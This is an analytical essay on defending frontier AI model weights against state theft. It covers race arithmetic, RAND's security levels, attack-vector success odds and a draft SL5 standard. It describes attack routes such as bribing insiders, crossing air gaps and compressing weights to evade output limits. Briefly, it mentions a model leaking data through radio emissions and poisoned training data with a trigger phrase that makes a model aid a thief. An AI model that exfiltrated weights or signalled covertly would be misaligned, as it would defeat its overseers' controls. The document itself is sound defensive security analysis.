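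Aschenbrenner considers the worst case to be a theft just as research becomes automated. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leader is six months ahead when its newest model triples the pace of its research, while the rival's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has done three years' worth of research at the old pace and the rival has done one, so the lead has grown to 30 months of ordinary progress. Now suppose the rival steals the model at the start of that year but, having fewer chips, works half as fast as the leader. The lead at the end of the year is then 18 months. The theft reduces the lead by 12 months, twice what it was when the theft happened, because the thief gained a faster pace as well as a better model.

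By this arithmetic, a theft at the end of the year would erase an even larger lead, of 30 months. But by then the leader would have had a year to use its models to repair vulnerable software, build defences and check that the models were safe. If the theft happened at the start, both countries would begin automating their research at almost the same time, and neither could slow down to check its systems without letting the other pass it.

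### How fast the lead grows back

A simple illustrative model shows what repeated thefts would do. It measures the lead by looking back, in months of the leader's own progress. A theft of the newest model sets the lead to zero. Each month after that, the leader makes one month of progress and the thief makes *r* months, where *r* is the thief's pace relative to the leader's. After *t* months the lead is therefore:

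(1 − *r*) × *t*

If the thief works half as fast as the leader, *r* is 0.5. A theft cuts a nine-month lead to zero, and six months later the lead is back to three months. Without the theft, it would have grown to twelve. If the thief succeeds again every six months, the lead never exceeds three months. The leader is somewhat better off than that, because a thief working at half speed would need six months to cover those three months of progress.

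The time a leader needs to rebuild its lead after a theft depends on *r*, the rival's pace as a fraction of the leader's. If *r* is 0.5, the leader needs 18 months without another theft to regain its nine-month lead. If *r* is 0.9, it needs seven and a half years. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of one to two years, and building even a one-year lead would take two years without another theft if *r* is 0.5.

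Recent history suggests that *r* has been high. The gap between Chinese and American labs has stayed between four and fourteen months since 2023. If Chinese labs had been improving at half the American pace, they would have fallen more than a year further behind by now. scaling01 estimates that Z.ai has been gaining 16 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 14 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. That makes *r* about 0.65 if Anthropic is the leader and more than 1 if OpenAI is.

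A thief that had caught up would probably not maintain that pace. Some of the pace came from following, which is easier than leading because others have already shown what works, and some came from American chips and from training on American models' answers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. If each release still brought the same improvement, its pace would fall by half. So 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a thief that is short of chips, but the evidence would also fit a much higher number.

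Nobody outside the intelligence services can give a reliable figure for how often thefts would succeed, so the following odds are illustrative too. If a lab has a 20 per cent chance each year of having its best model stolen, the probability that it avoids theft for three years is 0.8³, or 0.51. If three such labs have models of similar capability, the thief needs only one of them, and the probability that all three avoid theft over the same period is 0.51³, or 0.13, provided that the thefts are independent.

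The labs' risks wouldn't be entirely independent. The labs buy chips and software from some of the same suppliers, so one hidden flaw could expose them all, and defences that stop an attack on one lab might well stop the same attack on the others. The probability that all three stay safe would therefore be higher than 0.13, but never higher than the 0.51 for a single lab. Having several leading labs gives a country more chances to make a breakthrough, but it also gives spies more targets. For a 90 per cent chance that none of the three lost a model in three years, each would have to keep its annual risk down to about 1.2 per cent, if the risks were independent.

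### Whether more chips make up for a theft

People who think the United States could stay ahead after a theft usually point to its chips. They argue that after the theft, whoever has more compute will make faster progress. Anthropic argues that better algorithms cannot replace compute, because finding them requires experiments that use compute. A lab with more chips discovers more improvements, which make its chips more productive, and this advantage will compound faster as models do more of the research.

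If research speed were proportional to compute, the seven-to-one ratio would give China an *r* of about 0.14. The United States would then rebuild a nine-month lead in ten and a half months. Even with a theft every six months, its lead would grow to five months between thefts. The United States would then have good reason to care more about its chips than about its weights.

But research speed does not seem to be proportional to compute. Chinese labs have had perhaps a tenth of the world's supply, and they have not fallen steadily behind. Following was easier than leading, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If seven times as much compute only doubles the pace of research, *r* is back at 0.5. Automation could strengthen the link between compute and research speed, as Anthropic expects, because chips would then run automated researchers as well as experiments. Compute would then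 protect a lead better than it has so far.

How much of the lead would remain also depends on who controls the chips. American compute is divided among competing companies, which use a large part of it to serve customers. A Chinese government that stole the world's best model could devote its chips to a single project. Half of ChinaTalk's total would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while OpenAI had about 850,000 for research at the end of 2025. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in each of the two years before that, so it probably has much more now, and a Chinese project would struggle to make such a mixture of chips work together. Still, the national ratio of seven to one could shrink a lot if China pooled its chips and the United States did not.

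The ratio may grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute, already a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, could fall to around 1 per cent of it by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. But smuggling reduces the ratio. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If the American government relies on compute to keep its lead after a theft, it needs export controls that work considerably better than they have so far.

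Having more compute than the thief helps most with goals that require running many copies of a model for a long time, such as raising productivity across an economy or running a large research programme for years. It does much less to prevent hacking in the first weeks after a theft or to allow a safety pause.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known description of such a theft is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows an American lab called OpenBrain and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain develops models that speed up its own research. The first, Agent-1, would make Chinese research nearly 50 per cent faster if China stole it. Its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

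In the scenario, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders could take Agent-1 immediately, but they wait for a better model, at the risk that security will improve first. In February 2027, soon after OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government, they order the theft, and their hackers copy the model in under two hours with an insider's help. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network raises the alarm too late to stop them.

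The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. By then China has moved 40 per cent of its AI compute to one heavily protected site, cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails. Its spies have been taking algorithmic secrets from American labs for years, but Russia has no serious AGI project to use them in.

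Some of the scenario's assumptions have held up well. It put China six months behind in mid-2026, close to the estimates that CAISI and scaling01 made that July. It assumed China had about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, between Epoch AI's estimate of 10 per cent and ChinaTalk's of 14. In the scenario, the latest version of Agent-1 could double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027. METR's finding on faster progress at Anthropic is broadly similar, although METR measured something slightly different.

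The prediction of a centralised Chinese effort has been much less accurate. In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and soon has the power supply for the largest computing cluster in the world. In reality, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are still separate companies that release competing models, and Z.ai has sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site. Because Chinese companies rent so much of their compute abroad, putting 40 per cent of their total in one place would take more than 60 per cent of the chips physically in China.

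A real thief would therefore probably start with its chips scattered among rival companies, and would need longer than DeepCent to begin using a stolen model for research. The delay would give the United States some extra months. China's government could shorten it by ordering the companies to pool their chips, and having the world's best model would give it a strong reason to do so.

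## The five security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

Chinese intelligence could try to steal an American lab's weights with one bribed employee, or with a thousand specialists working for years. Defences that stop the first attempt might barely slow the second. RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and matches a security level (SL1 to SL5) to each. The same agency might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

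| Grade | Typical attacker | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur hacker | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | SL1 likely stops these attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | SL3 likely stops them |
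| OC4 | Leading intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | 1 year | $10 million | SL4 likely stops most |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly stop most |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude the tools and networks the attacker already has. An insider, such as a senior researcher, counts as OC3 despite having far less money and help than a crime syndicate, because the insider already has access to sensitive systems. Attackers in the top two grades can also use state powers, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

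Aschenbrenner's argument for a sprint needs the weights to stay secret, but none of the five levels, as defined, guarantees that. A lab at SL4 would likely stop most standard operations, so a few would still succeed, and the risk of theft grows if a state keeps trying. Nevo and colleagues are more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

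Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, senior staff at frontier labs and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published work, they listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to a model's weights. For most of these, they found public evidence that someone had used them successfully against a real target. They also included some newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

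| Category | Methods | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to take control of a computer |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Gets hold of somebody's means of logging in |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the system that decides who may log in |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a copy or an entrance with weaker protection |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Targets AI software, or learns about a model from its answers |
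| Reaching difficult data and networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or gets into computers with no outside connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Reaches the machines in person, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through the lab's suppliers or their products |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruits, threatens or plants people |

A lab has to defend against all nine categories of attack, because excellent protection against one does not stop another. If a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief can steal that copy and avoid the guards and encryption around the first one.

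Recruiting an insider is easier than many people assume. RAND points out that spies don't have to say who they work for, and can invent a cause that suits the employee. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, might help a stranger who claims to want to slow it down. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. A state can also train people before they apply for a job, then use them against whichever employer later becomes of interest, since many companies look for similar candidates.

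The experts estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method. They gave their own scores first, then responded to RAND's draft figures, and finally discussed them in workshops. Four of the 38 rows give an idea of the results:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
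| Placing an agent among job candidates | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

These are the odds that an attack gets the thief closer to the weights, and a complete theft usually takes several such steps. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 defences. For methods aimed at a particular defence, such as an air gap (physical separation from all outside networks), they assumed that the defence was also in place. So the last row means that a top-priority operation would probably get across an air gap, though the thief might then have to get past other defences to bring the weights out.

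In the full table, none of the 38 methods gives amateurs or lone professionals a better than 80 per cent chance of success. Two methods give OC3 attackers that good a chance, nine do for OC4 attackers, and twenty do for OC5 attackers, including every form of human intelligence. Nine methods have the lowest score for all attackers below OC4 and a higher score for OC5 (the study's text counts eight). A company that has dealt only with criminals may never have prepared for these nine.

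### From SL3 to SL5

Nevo and colleagues assigned each defence to the level matching the weakest grade of attacker with a better than 20 per cent chance of using the method that the defence guards against. They then adjusted the results with the experts. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 has also taken every measure from SL1 to SL3.

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good ordinary practice, such as prompt software updates, encryption and secure logins. At SL3, a lab has to assume that the thief may already work there. It keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers use the weights through software that prevents anyone from reading out the whole file. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people make copies. Restricting access already disrupts normal work, because popular tools for debugging and studying models give their users full access to the weights. The lab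 also screens its staff, watches for insider threats, and employs at least two dozen security specialists, or 5 per cent of its workforce if that is more.

The step to SL4 brings in defences against states. Because a state may have a large stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, the lab stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. RAND's main additions are:

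- **Isolation.** The weights sit on physically separate machines with a few defined connections to the outside, all of which run through simple, specialised hardware.
- **Limits on output.** Hardware, such as a deliberately slow cable, caps how much data can leave.
- **Confidential computing.** The chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area, where only approved code can run.
- **People.** The security team grows to about 100, at least ten of whom have dealt with state hackers, and can veto product decisions. Staff with direct access to the weights go through a programme like the one for Americans who handle nuclear weapons.

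The output limit makes the weights slow to steal because the file is so large. RAND suggests a cap of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, though it thinks the figure needs more research. For Kimi K3, whose file is about 1.56 terabytes, the cap would be 78 gigabytes a year, and a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole file. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of that data, because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough. Even then, the theft would take two years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

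Many labs would also have to change where they keep their models. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation that SL4 requires, though a more specialised service might. A company that rents most of its hardware, as OpenAI does, could not reach SL4 just by hiring more guards and security engineers.

SL5 goes further. A lab must keep every copy of the weights either on a network with no outside connection or inside tamper-proof hardware that can run the model but cannot release its weights. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody, however senior, works with the system alone. The lab writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and is almost as strict about hardware. It also gives bodyguards and counterintelligence support to people who handle sensitive material, to make it harder for spies to threaten them.

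RAND wants the number of independent security layers to double at each step, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the lab believes it would protect the weights even if all the others failed. With so many layers, the weights can stay protected even if an attacker, whose techniques may be years ahead of public knowledge, unexpectedly defeats a few of them.

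In 2024 RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5, partly because tamper-proof hardware for AI did not exist. It thought what was missing might take about five years to develop and put in place, probably with help from national security agencies.

### Training, internal use and public service

The same weights need different protection depending on what the lab is doing with them. During training, a fairly small group needs close access to the weights, and customers need no access. RAND therefore expects an SL5 lab to use a completely isolated network for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. Several people would have to approve anything that left the network, and no more than 50 gigabytes could leave in a month. At that rate, Kimi K3's file would take 31 months to remove, even if nobody noticed what it was.

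In a public service, by contrast, nobody has to read the weights, but millions of strangers send the model questions over the internet and receive its answers, so an air gap is impossible. Here RAND relies on the tamper-proof hardware. It would resemble the devices that banks and internet companies use to protect their most important cryptographic keys, which can sign a message with a key without revealing it.

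AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* quotes Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, on how far AI is from that standard. After decades of trial and error, cryptographers know that someone can use a key 100 million times without extracting it. There is no similar assurance for a model connected to the internet. Researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, which showed that a model's answers can reveal something about its weights.

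Output limits are also much harder to apply to a public service. Kimi K3's 78 gigabytes a year comes to about 2.5 kilobytes, or roughly 600 tokens, a second. If each answer appeared at 50 tokens a second, only a dozen customers could use the model at once. A lab could set up many protected servers, each with its own limit, but a thief who got into many of them could take data from each up to its limit. The experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

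A model that the lab uses only internally falls somewhere in between. No outsider needs access to it, but thousands of employees may use it, and so may software agents that read and write the company's code. RAND expects labs to run it in the same tamper-proof hardware as the public version. Labs could instead keep it on the isolated network and bring the work to it. That might suit a model used mainly for AI research, because 50 gigabytes a month is a lot of code and text. Such a model would be easier to protect than a public one, but it would earn nothing from customers, and the rest of the economy could not use it.

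Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest SL5 rules would apply only to small groups at the labs, because most work there doesn't need direct access to the full weights of the best model. He expected most people in those groups to dislike the rules.

### Which level a race requires

RAND puts industrial espionage organisations in OC3, so if a Chinese company paid an engineer to copy an American lab's weights, the lab would need SL3 to stop it. If Chinese state hackers attacked the lab as part of their regular work, that would be an OC4 operation, and the lab would need SL4. China's "ordinary" espionage could therefore require either level, depending on who runs it. Only a top-priority operation, with a thousand specialists and years to work, requires SL5.

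China could probably afford such an operation against a frontier lab. An OC5 budget of $1 billion is a fifth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate. The operation may cost even less than that, because states build tools once and use them against many targets, as RAND notes. Attention is probably scarcer than money. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these operations, so China's leaders would have to rank a lab's weights above nearly all their other intelligence targets.

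A publicly announced sprint would make them more likely to do so. A lab that needed SL4 before the announcement might then need SL5 for the same model.

Even a national project would not necessarily need SL5. Nevo considers SL5 necessary only if the project is so strategic that it must keep out top-priority state operations. AI Frontiers first reported him as saying that any Manhattan Project for AI would require SL5, and corrected this in May 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use the same attacker grades for algorithmic insights, also treat the levels as conditional. An organisation first decides what it wants to protect and from whom, then uses the framework to see what protection it would probably need.

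Whether the condition holds depends on what the lead is for. Someone who relies mainly on chips or faster adoption might settle for SL4 and accept some risk of theft by a top-priority operation. Aschenbrenner's version of the race needs SL5 or better, because a single theft by China could deprive the United States of both the military advantage and the time for safety that he wants.

SL4 would still be worth having in his version. It would likely stop most attempts by states that cannot mount an OC5 operation, which might spare the United States several new rivals at once. It would also force China to use one of its few top-priority operations and perhaps spend years on it, a delay that would preserve part of the lead.

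### Expert opinion about secret operations

The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, and about what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They disagreed most about the attackers who matter most in a race. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, which would make much of SL4 and SL5 wasted effort. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case a sprint that depends on secrecy can't succeed against a determined China. The study's definition of SL5 is a compromise between these views, and it could easily be wrong given how far apart they are.

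The scores are also less exact than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. Nevo and colleagues therefore describe each score as a rough centre of opinion. They did reject opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a kind of attacker could not use a method that such attackers had already used. But they could do this only for attacks that have become public. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the study may well underestimate what states can do.

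Another problem is that the scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. The grades measure attackers by staff, time and money, but AI models that find software flaws, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can now do some of the work of skilled staff. A group with ten people and $1 million may therefore be able to do things that the experts expected only from a much larger one. Defenders can use the same models to repair their software, so the net effect is uncertain, but a lab shouldn't assume that attackers with $1 million can still do only what they could in 2024.

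Testing can settle some of these questions. RAND wants labs to hire teams of skilled attackers, give them the system's design and an employee's login, and see whether they can get the weights out. Such a team can imitate a criminal gang or a rogue employee quite well. But no lab can hire a thousand people with secret techniques and give them years to break in, and the states that have such people don't publish their results. A lab that built everything on the SL5 list and saw no theft for three years still couldn't be sure whether it had kept the spies out or failed to notice them.

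## What the highest level of security would require, and what it would cost

RAND's description of SL5 lists measures, but not in enough detail for a company to order a building or a chip. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has started to write the detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1. Advisers on the draft, who do not necessarily endorse all of it, included senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put the draft on the programme of a workshop on AI data centre security.

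The draft covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and mostly relies on existing government standards for the rest. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, though OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A lab that has prepared should be able to put the full protection in place within six months of deciding to do so.

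Thiergart and colleagues consider a lab whose models can nearly do AI research by themselves. They expect the lab to earn more by using its best model for research than by selling access to it. This suits their design because the network has no connection to the public, so the lab could not offer the protected model over the internet. It could still sell access to weaker models from ordinary data centres.

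### The isolated network and its enclaves

Under the draft, a lab does its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network. The network can span several buildings, such as a remote data centre and an office in San Francisco, connected by encrypted lines. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks that hold the protected weights and the machines that must read them. The lab trains the model, runs it and studies its internal workings inside these enclaves.

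The air gap is meant to stop hackers who come in over the internet. The enclaves protect the weights from someone already on the lab's network, such as a researcher with a valid login. Code can run in an enclave only after staff have tested it and signed it cryptographically, and nobody can run commands there interactively. The rules are looser in the rest of the isolated network, where AI models can run their own experiments in sealed-off environments without full human review of the code. This should keep much of the research fast.

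Governments have used air-gapped networks for decades, but a frontier lab is unusually large and changes its software constantly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could allow full use of frontier models while defending them against a top-priority state operation.

The prospects are better for a site that only runs finished models. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), such a site can already be built to SL5 with proven technology, sooner than RAND expected in 2024. That technology includes data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND recommends these sites for national security and emergency response, but accepts that their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for many other uses.

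*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) proposes a similar design, with no networking, few people on site and a tolerance for delays. It concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential. This is a problem for research labs, which need something close to a general-purpose data centre because much of their work is changing the software.

### Shielded buildings and protected chips

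American intelligence agencies keep some of their most sensitive material in rooms that meet a standard called ICD 705. The draft applies parts of this standard to every place from which someone could access protected data. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. Staff leave wireless devices outside and enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. These measures are meant to stop intruders and eavesdroppers.

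Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with the work they do, so a spy with the right equipment can sometimes work out what they are processing. An advanced AI model might also vary the signals deliberately to send a message out. The draft therefore puts the machines that handle protected weights in shielded cabinets that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

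Governments already build shielded rooms, so this part of the draft is closest to existing practice. But the lab's own security chief would certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance that gives compared with government approval. They also don't know whether every cabinet needs the full 100 decibels of shielding. The answer could greatly change the cost of shielding hundreds of thousands of chips.

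The chips need more new technology than the buildings. An AI chip sits in a server alongside an ordinary processor, the host, which feeds it data and instructions. A hacker who controls the host of an unprotected server can read the weights from the chip's memory. To prevent this, the draft calls for chips that decrypt data only inside the chip and encrypt the results before the host can read them. The chips would also encrypt what they send to each other, run only signed code and detect physical tampering. A thief who hacked the host, tapped a cable or stole the whole server should then be unable to read the weights.

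Chips on the market do only some of this. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips have a confidential mode, but they rely on the host's processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Commercial chipmakers also don't try to prevent physical attacks.

A thief might also combine authorised operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that extracts the weights. Researchers have designed a system called Ascend-CC in which the chip also checks the order of operations. A lab could instead allow only large blocks of code that it has verified in advance, which wouldn't require the chipmaker's help but would make its programmers' work harder. Any feature that needs new hardware has to be in the chip's design before manufacturing starts, so labs have to ask for it years ahead.

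Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which security work mattered most. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, which suggests that neither is finished. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI labs.

### Staff, suppliers and poisoned data

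The draft gives every job at the lab a sensitivity level from 1 to 5, which is separate from the security levels SL1 to SL5. Only people at the top sensitivity level can enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights. A spy who had bribed one engineer would therefore probably have to bribe another.

Companies will find it hard to determine whom they can trust with this access. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form like the one for US security clearances, interviews with the person's references, and a new check every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs. But a company can use only records it can lawfully obtain, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it monitors its staff.

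Thiergart and colleagues name three open questions that could change the whole design: whether private vetting can be good enough without the government's help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether a long-distance link can be secure against a state.

Supply-chain checks are meant to catch hardware tampered with at the factory or on the way to the lab. The lab keeps a list of its suppliers, makes them pass its security requirements on to their subcontractors, and examines critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. It encrypts the lines between its buildings with two devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. It can't easily protect itself this way against flaws in AI chips, because few companies make the best ones. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) also warned that there was no time to move the supply chain to the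 United States.

Someone can tamper with training data too. A web page might contain text that makes a model trained on it misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input, and the poisoned model might then help a thief from inside the enclave. Under the draft, labs would hold all outside data in a separate area while software screens it and people review what the software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They want labs to record which version of the detector checked each piece of data, so that the labs can recheck it when detectors improve.

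### A limit on what can leave

Like RAND, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This limit should protect the weights even if a thief has got past the other defences unnoticed.

Transferring a two-terabyte file of model weights takes about four and a half hours at one billion bits per second. At 100,000 bits per second, it takes about five years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

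Anthropic already limits outgoing data in this way, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The draft does not set a rate, because the right one depends on the model's size and on who might steal it. RAND suggests a maximum of 50 gigabytes a month for an isolated SL5 network, or about 150 kilobits per second.

A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights, a threat that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines. If a tenth of the data is enough, as RAND advises labs to assume, the theft would take six months instead of five years. The lab would have to lower the limit to 10 kilobits per second to make it take five years again.

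The limit also slows legitimate work. At 100 kilobits per second, an enclave can send out about 3,000 tokens a second, enough for 60 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A lab with thousands of automated researchers would have to keep most of their output inside the enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and sending out summaries instead of full results. The protected model could also write short plans for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. At 1,000 tokens per plan, the enclave could send out about 11,000 plans an hour.

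All this works only because the weights are much larger than the output researchers need. An algorithmic insight that fits on one page would get through the same connection in less than a second.

### Training at several sites

The limit causes a bigger problem for training. A lab may want to split a large training run between several sites, for example because no single site has enough electricity. The sites then have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and a full set of updates is about as large as the model. At 100 kilobits per second, sending a single two-terabyte set would take five years.

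The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Anything too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who delivered two terabytes a day would carry as much data as a steady 185-megabit-per-second connection, nearly 2,000 times the limit.

Even so, the sites could exchange updates only once a day. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and adjusts the weights 100,000 times. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results at every adjustment. With a daily courier, each site would make 1,000 adjustments before receiving updates from the others, and the copies of the model would diverge.

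Reinforcement learning might be easier to split across several sites, because much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at problems, which each site can run separately. Thiergart and colleagues mention a daily exchange of drives for this kind of training, but only as a speculative example. They accept that training across sites may be impossible under their rules.

Fast links between the enclaves would solve the problem if they were secure, but the authors don't know whether even several encryption devices in a row could keep a state out. If they can't, a lab will have to choose between fitting its training run into one site and accepting weaker protection across several sites. A country that relies on its compute to stay ahead would give up part of that advantage by keeping each run at one site.

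### The cost in money, computing and working time

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need "tens of billions in funding". A national sprint could probably afford that, since an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. Some of the money would presumably buy chips that the labs need anyway. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

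Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on the same machine with the chips' confidential mode on and off. Turning it on reduced the work the chips did by 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company that probably benefits from low figures.

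*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces the loss to the connection between the host and the chip, because the chip itself calculates almost as fast as before. The same software lost about 10 per cent of its speed on one Blackwell chip and about 26 per cent on the much faster B300. Faster chips may therefore lose even more unless engineers adapt the software.

Losing computing power may slow research by a smaller percentage than the share of compute lost. If seven times as much compute only doubles the pace of research, a 26 per cent loss of compute slows research by about 10 per cent, and a 3 per cent loss slows it by about 1 per cent. But today's confidential mode is weaker than what the draft calls for, and these tests don't measure the effect on people.

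This level of security would probably slow people down more than it slows the chips. A researcher who can now change a line of code and run it immediately would have to wait for someone to test and sign it before it could run on a protected model. Some safety research would be especially affected, because people who study a model's internal workings need its weights and would have to work in the enclaves. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a lead in order to have time for safety.

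Protecting algorithmic insights to the same standard would interfere with daily work even more. At the highest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers in the most sensitive groups could not work in any other group. They would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. The rules would allow no exceptions, even if a critical system broke down.

Thiergart warned in 2025 that dividing up information as strictly as the government does would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She also doubted that top engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. Neither she nor Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated how large the slowdown would be. According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, which could provide some measurements.

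### Whether a 10 per cent slowdown is worth it

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the example of security measures that slow research by 10 per cent, and describes the labs' choice as a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepts the slowdown falls behind its American competitors, while the whole country benefits from keeping the model secret, so each lab has a reason to do less than the country needs. He thinks the country should gladly accept 90 per cent of its research speed, because otherwise everything would be stolen and it would have no advantage.

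Nevo agrees that competition discourages labs from investing in security on their own, and adds that they bear only a fraction of the harm from an attack. For example, if a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, the company would lose no profits in peacetime. Lab employees have described a similar problem with safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

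Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that theft is certain without the extra security and impossible with it. A simple sum with invented numbers can test his argument under less extreme assumptions. Measured in months of lead, security pays if:

(fall in theft probability) × (lead lost to theft) > (slowdown) × (months)

Suppose the United States has a nine-month lead and a theft would erase all of it. If security measures slow development by 10 per cent, they shorten the lead by 3.6 months over 36 months. To make up for that, they have to reduce the probability of theft over the same period by 40 percentage points, for example from 60 to 20 per cent.

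| Slowdown over 36 months | Months of lead lost | Fall in theft probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 4 points |
| 3% | 1.1 | 12 points |
| 10% | 3.6 | 40 points |
| 20% | 7.2 | 80 points |
| 25% | 9.0 | 100 points |
| 30% | 10.8 | Impossible |

A 30 per cent slowdown loses more than the whole lead, so by this measure it would not be worthwhile even if it prevented a theft that was otherwise certain.

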